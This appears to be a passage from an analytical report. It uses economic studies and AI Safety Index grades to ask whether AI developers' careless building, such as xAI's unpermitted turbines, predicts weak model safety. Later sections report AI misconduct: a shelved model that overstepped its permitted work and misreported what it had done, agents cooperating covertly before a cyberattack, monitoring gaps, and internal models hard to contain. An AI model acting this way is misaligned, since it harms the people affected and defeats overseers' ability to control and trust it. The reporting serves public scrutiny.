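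Garages in busy areas might just see cars in better condition, so Bennett and colleagues looked for signs of cheating. Pass rates did not rise with the number of garages nearby at 442 sites that test only their owner's vehicles, such as police cars, and so have no customers to lose. A mechanic can cheat by erasing the fault codes in a car's computer, and the rules make this easier to get away with on cars from model years 1996–2000 than on newer ones. Extra rivals raised the pass rate for the older cars and had almost no effect on the newer ones, so competition led to cheating only where cheating was easy.

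Garages in their first year responded to each extra rival about four times as strongly as established ones. That fits xAI, which also entered a crowded market late. But new garages with no rival nearby were stricter than established ones, and on these estimates they became more lenient than established ones only when they had five or more rivals.

The effect of one more rival is small compared with the amount of cheating. Earlier studies in California, Mexico and New York estimated that garages fraudulently pass 20–50% of the cars that should fail, so many garages would probably cheat even with fewer rivals. Drivers also want the garage to cheat, whereas no customer asks an AI developer to run turbines without a permit. But customers want computing capacity quickly, and Anthropic and Google paid xAI's parent company for it. Customers might reward a developer for loosening a model's safeguard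 that gets in their way, but not for skipping a test that would have protected them.

Carmakers also cheated more where competition was fiercer, according to a study described in Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat*. The researchers measured competition by each manufacturer's market share and by how many similar models a buyer could choose instead. They used cars' actual emissions, which are a better guide than laboratory tests that a car's software can detect.

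### Scientists racing to publish

Developing an AI model is closer to scientific research than to testing cars, because much of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The database scores how well each structure fits the experimental evidence, so Hill and Stein could measure quality without relying on anyone's opinion.

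The researchers used what was already known about each protein to predict how many citations its structure would attract, then compared proteins near the top of that range with those near the bottom. Teams were 60% more likely to race each other on the promising proteins. They finished those structures more than two months sooner, but the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower. On a bell curve, that drop would move a structure from the middle to about the 24th percentile.

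Promising proteins might also be harder to work on. To allow for this, Hill and Stein looked at publicly funded groups that cared less about being first. Their mission was to cover as many proteins as possible, and they published only about a fifth of their structures in journals. The quality of their work also fell on promising proteins, but by less, and Hill and Stein attribute the difference of 0.4 standard deviations to competition. On the least promising proteins, these groups and other scientists did equally good work.

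Hill and Stein also compared projects led by the same researcher, to check whether careless people were drawn to popular topics. The same researcher produced lower-quality structures on promising projects than on others. So rushed work at an AI developer can be good evidence of a race without showing much about the person who did it.

In a survey experiment, Hill and Stein asked 309 of these biologists to imagine a project. Those told that a rival was probably working on the same thing expected to finish in 11 months, while those told that they were probably alone expected to take 17. Yet the first group planned almost as many checks, scoring 3.4% lower on a list of six that included repeating the key experiments and proofreading the paper. An AI developer under similar pressure might run every test it has promised but spend less time on each, which outsiders would find hard to detect. In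 nearly all the other fields surveyed, a likely rival also made researchers plan faster work and fewer checks.

Other teams later redid many of the rushed structures and recovered about three-quarters of the lost quality. Hill and Stein estimate that this repeated work has cost $2.3–6.6 billion since 1971. Scientists can tolerate some haste because they can repeat an experiment. AI developers can also fix many faults after release, but they can't undo a catastrophe.

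### Short of money or short of time

A firm can also cut corners on its own workers' safety. Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces with company accounts for 2002–2009. They compared each workplace with itself over time and allowed for changes in its industry and state. When a company's debt rose by one standard deviation relative to its assets, its injury rate was 5.6% higher the following year.

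Badly managed firms might have both more debt and more accidents, so Cohn and Wardlaw also studied three events outside firms' control that changed how much cash they had: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. They estimate that a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow lowers the injury rate by 8.4–11.9%. An earlier study found that firms with more debt commit fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw reply that it used a small sample and counted violations instead of injuries. A firm can make work more dangerous without breaking a rule, for instance by cutting maintenance to the legal minimum.

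Pressure from investors seems to have a similar effect. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017), the accounting professors Judson Caskey and Bugra Ozel report that injury rates were about 12% higher at companies whose profits exactly met or barely beat analysts' forecasts than at other companies. They chose these companies because their managers have often strained to meet the forecasts. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* gives a range of 5–15%, from data for 2002–2011. Injuries were more common where these companies had cut optional spending, which probably included training and supervision, and where they got more output from each worker.

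The link was weaker in heavily unionised industries, in states where injuries raise a firm's insurance costs more, and at firms with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. Managers under pressure were more careful when an injury would cost the firm something, which supports the argument that developers have more reason to be careful with models than with turbines, at least when they would have to pay for a model's failures.

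Scrutiny from analysts may also improve safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* reports lower injury rates at firms that more analysts follow, especially where unions and internal oversight are weak. Analysts might simply prefer well-run firms, but the finding is a reason not to treat investors only as a source of pressure.

AI developers have had plenty of money and very little time, so the most useful comparison is an industry in a boom. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, studied American metal mines over three decades, using the world prices of 16 metals. A higher price gives a mine more money for safety equipment, but it also makes safety training more expensive, because the ore that miners could have produced in that time is worth more.

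The second effect was larger. When the price of a mine's metal rose by 1%, injuries per full-time worker rose by 0.15% and safety violations by 0.13%. Violations that inspectors blamed on the employer's negligence or wilful conduct rose by 0.05%. If the relationship holds for larger changes, a 50% rise in price would mean about 7% more injuries.

Charles and colleagues then separated the effect of having more cash from the effect of time being worth more by looking at mining companies that produce several metals. If the price of copper rises, a company with a copper mine has more cash to spend on its silver mine, but an hour's work at the silver mine is worth no more than before. In cases like this, injuries fell at the mine whose metal had not risen in price. Extra cash made mines safer, but they became more dangerous when a delay would lose the company more money.

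xAI's position in 2025 was similar. It could afford catalysts for its turbines, and what it lacked was months. But the mining study is not evidence of a race. Metal prices are set on world markets, and a mine would be just as tempted to hurry if it had no rivals. It supports the simpler explanation that developers hurry because early revenue is valuable.

### Competition and cleaner factories

Research on factory pollution is less consistent. Simon and Prince (2016), in *The effect of competition on toxic pollution releases*, used five years of data from thousands of American facilities in hundreds of industries. They measured competition with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares. The index is 25% for four equal firms and 20% for five. Each percentage-point fall in the index went with a fall of nearly 2% in a typical facility's toxic releases, so going from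 four equal firms to five would cut its releases by nearly 10%.

Simon and Prince found signs that facilities facing more competition produced less and did more to control their pollution. They also found no evidence that competition raised total pollution, which counts against the view that competition generally makes firms behave worse. But the AI industry differs in an important way, because established developers have responded to new rivals by building more, whereas an old factory that loses customers to a new one makes less and pollutes less.

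Other studies of pollution disagree with one another:

- Polemis and Stengos (2019), in *Does competition prevent industrial pollution?*, used data from 1987 to 2012 and found that pollution is highest at middling levels of concentration. Adding rivals would then make matters worse in a market that one firm dominates and better in a market that is already crowded. Polborn's model of dangerous technology has a similar shape, with two rivals as the worst case.
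- Pursiainen, Sun and Xiang (2025) link competition to higher carbon emissions, particularly in areas with weak social norms. The link is at least as strong at firms whose shareholders invest for the long term, so patient owners may not be enough to make a firm careful.
- *Competition, Chromium, and Contracts* finds that competition for government contracts has a negligible effect by itself on how much chromium, a toxic metal, contractors release.

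Firms also compete for staff, and this can lead them to pollute less. Ha's *Anticipated Entry, Labor Market Competition, and Toxic Releases* compares American counties that won a large new factory with counties that narrowly missed out. Existing plants in the winning counties, which now had to compete for workers, soon cut toxic releases on their own sites by about 9.3%. The effect was stronger where local people cared about the environment. The plants did not reduce their off-site releases, which their workers would have been less likely to notice.

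AI developers compete hard for researchers, some of whom care a great deal about safety. Ha's finding suggests that this competition could push firms to work more carefully on models, though mainly on the parts that staff can see. It gives firms much less reason to fit catalysts to their turbines, except where researchers live nearby.

The number of rivals therefore matters less than what they compete for. Garages gain customers by being lenient, scientists gain credit by being first, and factories that need workers attract them by being cleaner. Competition is most likely to lead to corner-cutting when speed or leniency wins business and the harm falls on outsiders or stays hidden. Building a data centre with its own gas plant meets those conditions. Model development meets them only in part, because customers and staff notice and punish some failures.

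### From one kind of rule to another

Many studies have used Violation Tracker to examine whether firms that break environmental rules also tend to break other rules. The database, compiled by the nonprofit Good Jobs First, lists penalties that American federal agencies have imposed on companies. It includes nearly 400,000 penalties between 2000 and 2019 for offences involving pollution, workplace safety, wages, price-fixing and many other matters.

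*Non-Financial Corporate Misconduct and Earnings Restatements* uses these penalties to study the accounts of 6,297 firms. In a given year, about 7% of the firms received a penalty and about 9% restated their accounts, meaning that they corrected published accounts because of an error, fraud or misuse of the accounting rules. Restatements were significantly more common in years when a firm was penalised for something unrelated to its accounts, and they were also more common in the years that followed. Larger penalties were also associated with more restatements.

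The study compared firms in the same industry with similar profits, debts, age, auditors and share performance. Its listed controls don't include the firm's size or how often inspectors visited it, and either could produce a link even if a firm's character had no effect. If each plant has a 2% chance of a penalty each year, a firm with 50 plants has a 64% chance of at least one, even if it is as careful as a firm with one plant. The larger firm also has more complicated accounts, and so more chances to make a mistake in them. Controlling for age and for the use of a large auditor probably removes some of this problem, but not all. In a sample this large, a link can also be statistically significant but weak.

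The same article describes research closer to the question about AI. Altamuro and colleagues found that drug companies that failed inspections by the Food and Drug Administration were more likely to restate their accounts. The people who keep a drug factory sterile don't prepare the accounts, much as the people who order turbines don't test models, so the link suggests that standards can spread through a company. Kedia and colleagues found that violations of environmental, safety and competition law predict later financial fraud, and they suggest that some firms have a culture of "pushing the envelope". However, Chang and colleagues found no link in Taiwan between weak controls over operations and restated accounts.

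Two kinds of misconduct can also share a cause other than a special flaw in the firm. Raghunandan (2021), in *Financial misconduct and employee mistreatment*, studied wage theft, the denial of pay or benefits that workers are legally owed. Violation Tracker lists when these offences started and ended, so Raghunandan could tell which kind of misconduct came first. Firms that just met or barely beat profit forecasts were 13.7% more likely to commit wage theft, and their penalties were about 10% larger. The Journalist's Resource notes that the analysis adjusted for how common violations were in each industry, which partly reflects how closely the government was monitoring it.

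Between 2008 and 2013, federal appeals courts in some parts of the United States made it easier to hold executives personally liable for wage theft, while courts elsewhere made it harder. Wage theft fell at firms based where liability increased and rose where it decreased. A court ruling doesn't immediately change a firm's culture, so much of the misconduct must have depended on incentives. But firms with a worse history of breaking rules committed more wage theft, so something like character also mattered.

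Raghunandan found that one kind of misconduct can replace another, which is the study's most awkward finding for the inference from building to model safety. Firms were less likely to commit financial misconduct while they were getting away with wage theft, and more likely to after they were caught. A firm that needs a certain profit can get it by underpaying workers or by misstating its accounts, and it doesn't need to do both. Similarly, Raghunandan and Ruchti (also described in the article on restatements) found that firms penalised for safety violations in one state later had fewer violations there and more in other states.

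AI developers might make similar trades with time. A company that saves several months by running turbines before they are permitted may feel less need to save two weeks on a safety test. If a court then ordered the turbines shut down, the company's managers might test less to recover the lost time. No study has tested this on AI developers, so it's uncertain whether unpermitted turbines would make careless model testing more or less likely.

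### How far turbines should change an opinion about models

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there are 100 AI developers, of whom 50 are indifferent, meaning they give little weight to harm to others, and 50 are considerate. An indifferent developer runs turbines without a permit with probability 0.6, and a considerate one does so with probability 0.2.

That gives 40 developers with unpermitted turbines, of which 30 are indifferent and 10 are considerate. For an outsider, seeing the turbines therefore raises the chance that a developer is indifferent from 50% to 75%, which is a large change from one observation.

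Suppose that indifferent developers skimp on model safety with probability 0.7 and considerate ones with probability 0.4. If we don't know whether a developer has turbines, the chance that it skimps is 55%. Among the 40 developers with turbines, 21 of the 30 indifferent ones and 4 of the 10 considerate ones skimp, which is 62.5% overall. Learning that a developer has turbines therefore raises the probability that it is indifferent by 25 percentage points, but raises the probability that it skimps on model safety by only 7.5.

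The effect shrinks because running turbines without a permit is an imperfect sign that a developer is indifferent, and indifference is an imperfect sign that it skimps. The chance of skimping rises by the increase in the chance of indifference (0.25) times the gap in skimping rates between indifferent developers and others (0.3), which is 7.5 percentage points. Even proof that a developer was indifferent would raise the chance of skimping only to 70%. Restraint is weak evidence too. If a developer could have run turbines without a permit but waited for one, the chance that it skimps would fall from 55% to 50%.

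Other assumptions give different results. Each row of the table changes one part of the example.

| Change to the example | Chance of indifference after seeing turbines | Chance of skimping before | Chance of skimping after |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 55% | 62.5% |
| Considerate developers almost never run unpermitted turbines (0.05) | 92% | 55% | 68% |
| A regulator says no permit is needed, so more of both kinds run them (0.8 and 0.5) | 62% | 55% | 58% |
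| Only 10% of developers are indifferent | 25% | 43% | 47.5% |
| Model safety depends heavily on character (0.9 and 0.2) | 75% | 55% | 72.5% |
| Model safety depends slightly on character (0.46 and 0.4) | 75% | 43% | 44.5% |

The third row is closest to xAI's position in the summer of 2025, just after Mississippi's letter. xAI's decision to add turbines the following spring, when it knew EPA disagreed, is stronger evidence about its character.

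In the last row, indifferent developers are 15% more likely than considerate ones to skimp. Caskey and Ozel found an effect of roughly that size for injuries, as did Raghunandan for wage theft. Those studies measured financial pressure, not character, so they are only a rough guide. But if the true gap is that small, how a developer runs its turbines is almost useless as evidence of how careful it is with its models.

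The example also assumes that character is the only connection between turbines and model safety. Turbines are stronger evidence than these figures indicate if the same deadline governs both, and weaker evidence if saving time on one reduces the need to save it on the other.

### If every developer runs the turbines

Suppose the race becomes so intense that indifferent and considerate developers behave alike. Each runs unpermitted turbines with probability 0.8 and skimps on model safety with probability 0.8. Seeing unpermitted turbines at one developer then leaves the chance that it is indifferent at 50%, because a considerate developer would have been just as likely to run them. But outsiders who didn't already know how intense the race was would learn something about its intensity.

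To see how much, suppose outsiders start out thinking that pressure is equally likely to be intense or mild, and that developers behave as in the first example if it is mild. The table shows what outsiders should conclude from different observations, assuming that every developer they observe had a real chance to run the turbines and made its own decision.

| What outsiders see | Pressure is intense | A developer with turbines is indifferent | That developer skimps | A rival nobody has observed skimps |
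|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% | 50% | 68% | 68% |
| One developer, which runs turbines | 67% | 58% | 74% | 72% |
| Five developers, all running turbines | 97% | 51% | 79% | 79% |
| Five developers, only one running turbines | 2% | 74% | 63% | 56% |

When all five developers run turbines, outsiders learn almost nothing about the character of any one of them. They should worry about the whole industry, and just as much about a rival that has never built a power plant. Hill and Stein found this pattern in science, where the same researchers did worse work when they faced competition on a project.

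When only one of the five developers runs turbines, outsiders should be much more suspicious of that developer's character than of the others'. They should also conclude that pressure is probably mild, because the other four held back. In this example, the evidence of mild pressure outweighs the evidence of bad character, so the estimated chance that even the offender will skimp falls from 68% to 63%.

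A more common practice is stronger evidence of pressure but counts less against the firm that does it, so the same observation can't fully support both versions of the inference.

The chance that pressure is intense depends heavily on how many of the four rivals were free to run turbines. If only two were, it would be 18% instead of 2%. If only one was, it would be 40%, not far below outsiders' starting estimate of 50%.

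## What the same firms' model safety records show

If carelessness with turbines carries over to models, the firms that built most carelessly should also have the weakest records on model safety. xAI fits this prediction, because outside experts graded it lowest among the American developers they assessed. Among the other firms, there is no clear relationship between the two records. Several firms with cleaner building records have weakened their safety promises, and one of them gave competition as a reason.

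### How reviewers grade the firms

The fullest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, especially AI. The institute's staff gathered evidence on nine developers up to 3 June, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies against fixed standards in the areas they knew best, from A+ (4.3 points) to F (0), and chose how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then averaged the six areas.

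| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall grade (points) | C+ (2.66) | C (2.28) | C (2.01) | D+ (1.32) | F (0.65) |
| Risk assessment | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety frameworks | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Existential safety | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |
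| Answered the institute's survey | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

No firm does well on "existential safety", which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Risk assessment includes outside testing before a release. OpenAI leads in that area because it runs a wide range of tests and works with many outside testers.

xAI has a published safety framework and has updated it. But the reviewers found no procedure connecting a dangerous test result to a decision about release, so the thresholds in the framework don't bind the company to anything. They also found no published tests of whether xAI's models could carry out AI research, and no evidence of a meaningful safety team.

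OpenAI's written framework is firmer. The company promises not to release a model with "High" dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and to apply safeguards during development if a model reaches "Critical". But its leaders can still reject their safety group's advice, and the reviewers want that power removed. The reviewers couldn't tell who at Google DeepMind could stop a release without the executives' agreement. They criticised Meta for enforcing an agreement that forbids a former employee or others from disparaging the company, because they thought this undermined its whistleblowing policy.

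Microsoft is missing from the table because the institute didn't grade it. The institute chose companies partly by how well their models ranked on a public leaderboard in April 2026. Microsoft has published a safety framework, but without a grade its record can't be compared with the others on the same scale.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of its reviewers share that concern. These views may explain why even the best firm gets only a C+. They matter less for comparing firms, unless reviewers are also harder on companies whose leaders play down the danger.

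The order isn't stable, however. In the previous edition, which Fortune (2025) described in December 2025, xAI came fourth of eight and Meta sixth. xAI had by then run unpermitted turbines in both Memphis and Southaven, so a comparison that month would have put the most careless builder ahead of Meta on model safety. xAI has since fallen to seventh, but it scored only about 0.2 points less than the fifth and sixth firms, the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud.

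### Conduct or disclosure?

The Future of Life Institute says it struggles to tell a firm with poor safety practices from one that says little about them, and that it can't independently check what companies tell it. xAI answered the institute's survey for earlier editions but not for this one, so some of its fall could be due to the missing answers rather than worse safety practices.

xAI also got an F for current harms, a grade that depends more on standard safety tests and a company's record of incidents than on what the company publishes, so a lack of disclosure probably doesn't fully explain its low grades. But companies with published safety frameworks don't always do better. Meta has one and got a D- for current harms, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have none and both got a C-.

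*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research group FAR.AI, reported that safeguards held on an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model but failed on models from xAI and Google. xAI's poor result matches its grade, but Google's doesn't match its C. The test covered one kind of safeguard on one model from each firm, so it can't replace the wider grades.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the model's safety documentation about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and took about six weeks to do the same. A late report may mean that the tests weren't finished at release, or only that nobody had written them up. Either way, outsiders couldn't examine the evidence until the model was in use, just as residents of Memphis saw no modelling of the turbines' exhaust until the turbines had been running for months.

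Laws now require some of these documents, so publishing them is weaker evidence of a firm's character than it was in 2023. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, largely to meet European and Californian rules, and it also has a framework it wrote for itself. Four of its rivals, including xAI, also published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached. It is more informative to look at what a framework obliges a company to do than at whether the company has one.

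### Anthropic's change of policy

Safety frameworks commonly include a promise to stop developing a model if dangerous abilities appear before the right precautions are ready, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research institute GovAI, explains that the original policy committed Anthropic to pause development and release if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level of danger.

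Anthropic (2026) replaced that policy on 24 February. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The recommendations for the industry are more demanding, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic's reasoning, set out in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), is close to economists' race models. The company argues that the danger to society depends on every developer, and that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the firms with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic told Business Insider that the decision reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors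 are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

Anthropic still promises to delay in some circumstances. The table gives its commitments as of July 2026.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It is clearly ahead with a highly capable model | To delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, but only while it believes it has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards | To match or exceed them, delaying if necessary |
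| A competitor adopts a better precaution that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No specific promise, though it would "strongly consider" pausing |

Anthropic's firmest promise to delay lapses just as a race becomes close. That is the most dangerous situation in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a leader with a small advantage takes few precautions. Safety would then depend on what Anthropic's executives decide at the time, with a rival about to overtake them.

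This is the best evidence that competition has loosened a safety commitment, because Anthropic itself says so. But the old promise was weaker than it looked, since Anthropic could always revise the policy, and earlier versions specifically allowed it to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, regrets the loss of firm barriers to releasing a model but thinks dropping a commitment openly is more honest than breaking it quietly.

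The new policy also requires Anthropic to publish regular reports on the risks from its models and, in some circumstances, to have outsiders review them. An April revision let the trust that helps oversee the company request such a review and approve the reviewers. At least 200 employees must see the unredacted reports. Independent reviewers also check, about once a year, whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. These measures make it easier to find out what Anthropic did, but they don't oblige it to stop.

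Later that year, Anthropic paused some training for several weeks in the summer, even though it had already given up its general promise to pause. The strength of a company's commitments doesn't show whether it has taken precautions.

### Other promises and shorter tests

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause on their own if a model approached a danger threshold. None of these four is known to have run a large power plant without a permit, which suggests that firms with careless managers aren't the only ones to loosen their promises. xAI isn't on the list, perhaps because it had promised less to begin with.

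According to The Decoder, the 2025 clause that lets OpenAI loosen its requirements after a rival's risky release applies only if the change does not raise the overall level of risk. But OpenAI makes that judgement itself, and a company under pressure could persuade itself that another risky model adds little to the overall risk once one is already available.

A dispute over military work early in 2026 showed the commercial temptation. Anthropic refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* reports that the department cut its use of Claude, and that within hours OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns. A firm that holds back can therefore lose a customer without stopping the use it objects to. But Anthropic's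 app then rose to the top of Apple's download chart, so some of the public seems to have rewarded its refusal.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, blames the companies for the competitive pressure they complain about. He told Axios that they had spent years stalling regulation that would have bound all of them. If he is right, competition explains why a firm loosens its promises but doesn't excuse the firm, which helped keep that competition unregulated.

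There is less evidence about how long firms spend on testing. In April 2025, the *Financial Times* reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that some testers had only days to examine new models, while GPT-4's testers had six months. OpenAI said that automated tests had made the work more efficient, which is plausible because a computer can run thousands of routine checks overnight. But automated tests don't help much with finding abilities that nobody yet knows to look for, and one GPT-4 tester told the newspaper that some dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

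Anthropic relaxed its timetable too. In October 2024 it extended the longest interval between comprehensive assessments from three months of accumulated improvements to six. It said the shorter interval had made its teams run frequent tests instead of running thorough ones and improving their methods. The longer interval could therefore have led to better testing, even though an outsider who looked only at the number of months would see a cut in safety.

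By July 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also each supported some kind of pause. The Future of Life Institute notes that every offer depends on other well-resourced companies, in several countries, stopping at the same time under terms that outsiders can verify. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Sam Altman discussed a joint voluntary pause with OpenAI's staff in September, and that agreement with rivals might be hard to reach. The race models predict such offers from firms that would like to slow down together but not alone. The offers would also suit a firm that wanted to look careful without giving anything up.

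### The model OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), a Reuters report carried by CNA, says the model was due to appear in ChatGPT and Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI shelved a finished product that customers were waiting for, which is better evidence of restraint than a promise about a future model.

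GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor in two alignment tests. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, one test measured whether the model stayed within the work it had permission to do, and the other measured whether it accurately reported what it had done. Beaumont reports that the model had also become more persistent at finishing tasks, which OpenAI could have sold as an improvement. The faults seem related to this persistence, because a persistent model has more occasions to go past a limit that stands in its way.

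The delay also has less flattering explanations. OpenAI was short of computing power that month and had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan, Siddiqui reports. It therefore had less to lose by delaying a model that would attract more customers. The announcement also came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when looking responsible was useful. But a shortage of chips wouldn't require OpenAI to tell the public that its new model was more deceptive than the old one, so the safety explanation still fits the details best.

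OpenAI's delay was also fairly short. It released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so its customers waited weeks for an improvement. xAI would probably have had to wait two to seven months for its permit at Southaven. OpenAI's restraint shows that a large developer will sometimes accept a delay of several weeks for safety, but it doesn't show that a developer would accept a delay of half a year.

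*Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) gives OpenAI credit for the decision but objects that a private company shouldn't make it. The same objection applies to xAI's choice of which turbines to fit with catalysts. Both companies may have chosen well, but no one outside them had the authority to make them do so.

OpenAI seems to accept part of this criticism. On the day it confirmed the cancellation, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to prepare structured safety documents before continuing any advanced reinforcement learning run. Like an air permit, this would require analysis before the risky activity. OpenAI treats the full version, a rigorous argument like those used in aviation and nuclear power, as a goal, and is still drafting the framework that would turn the practice into rules.

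In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards at each stage, from containing models during research to monitoring them after release. OpenAI said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The shelved model supports that statement, although only OpenAI knows how many other releases they delayed.

Some delays in 2026 are weak evidence of the firms' own caution. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 because of security concerns. OpenAI first gave the model only to trusted partners, then released it to the public on 9 July, according to *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). The government had also made Anthropic suspend its Fable 5 model within days of its release. A company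 that waits because officials tell it to is in the same position as Oracle waiting for its pipeline in New Mexico.

### Lapses that outsiders learned of late

The public record is also incomplete on the most important points. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how important details of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models emerged only in the following weeks. In October the testing nonprofit METR reported gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents.

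OpenAI and Anthropic have the best grades in the index, although Anthropic had reported incidents of its own. OpenAI came first for risk assessment, and the index was published the same month as the attack. The institute's staff had stopped gathering evidence in early June, before the attack. The reviewers couldn't have found the gaps in monitoring from published documents, so a company with a good grade can still have a serious hidden problem.

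The lapses don't necessarily mean that OpenAI and Anthropic are less careful than xAI or Meta. METR found the gaps because OpenAI gave a METR researcher access. A firm that gave outsiders no access, or didn't look for such problems itself, would seem to have a cleaner record. Campaigners could fly a thermal camera over xAI's turbines without its permission, so a lack of evidence of problems is much more meaningful at a building site than inside an AI company.

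Employees see more than outsiders do. On 24 November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that many staff at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some employees thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. Staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

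OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe, and that Anthropic might slow down or hold back. Both replies suggest that managers are taking the concern seriously. But the companies had already built models that their own staff doubted they could control, which suggests that development had moved faster than the precautions. Withholding such a model protects the public from misuse by customers, but the model could still escape during testing, and outsiders have even less to examine.

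Almost nothing is public about whether data centres built in a hurry protect model weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards. The Future of Life Institute didn't grade firms' spending on this protection because they rarely disclose it. For the most dangerous models, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt roughly the fourth of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, but it doesn't promise to reach that level if other firms don't. Earlier, in May 2025, it narrowed the security standard for its current models so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic said that few employees could steal the weights and that the main danger at that stage lay elsewhere.

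Running Claude at Colossus presumably requires Anthropic to load the model's weights onto a rival's computers. Anthropic's policy makes a senior official responsible for checking that major contracts comply with it, but nobody outside the company knows what such a check found at Colossus, or whether the speed of construction affected the result.

### Do careful builders get better grades?

A rank correlation measures how closely two orders agree. It is 1 if they are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The usual formula takes the difference, *d*, between each firm's two ranks:

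correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of *d*²) / (*n*³ − *n*)

where *n* is the number of firms. With six firms, a result must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a match at least that strong, in either direction, less than one time in 20. Six firms can stand in 720 different orders. Only 24 of them, or 3.3%, give a correlation of at least 0.89 or at most −0.89. The next possible value, 0.83, is already too easy to reach by luck, since 42 orders, or 5.8%, match at least that well in one direction or the other.

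Microsoft has no grade, so only five firms can be compared, and with so few, only a perfect match between the safety and building rankings would be statistically significant. Anthropic has the highest grade, followed by OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Ranking the firms on building conduct takes more judgement. xAI is clearly last. OpenAI's partners switched to fuel cells in New Mexico, which is a reason to place OpenAI ahead of Meta. The positions of Anthropic and Google depend on how much blame a tenant deserves for the turbines that power its rented computers, and on whether Google broke Finnish rules when it cleared trees before an environmental review.

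| How to judge building conduct | Order, most careful first | Correlation with grades | Without xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the leases | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Count the leases against tenants | OpenAI, Meta, Anthropic, Google, xAI | 0.5 | 0 |
| Count the leases, and assume that Google's clearing was lawful | OpenAI, Meta, Google, Anthropic, xAI | 0.3 | −0.4 |

None of these results is statistically significant. With xAI included, the correlation is always positive, because xAI is last in both rankings however the other firms are ranked. Without xAI, it ranges from strongly positive to moderately negative, and the pattern holds only if renting computers at Colossus doesn't count against Anthropic. Even a perfect match among the remaining four firms would not be significant, because two random rankings of four firms would be identical or exactly reversed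 8% of the time.

The institute says its grades don't capture environmental costs, so the comparison at least isn't circular. But reviewers who had read about xAI's turbines might still have judged its models more harshly.

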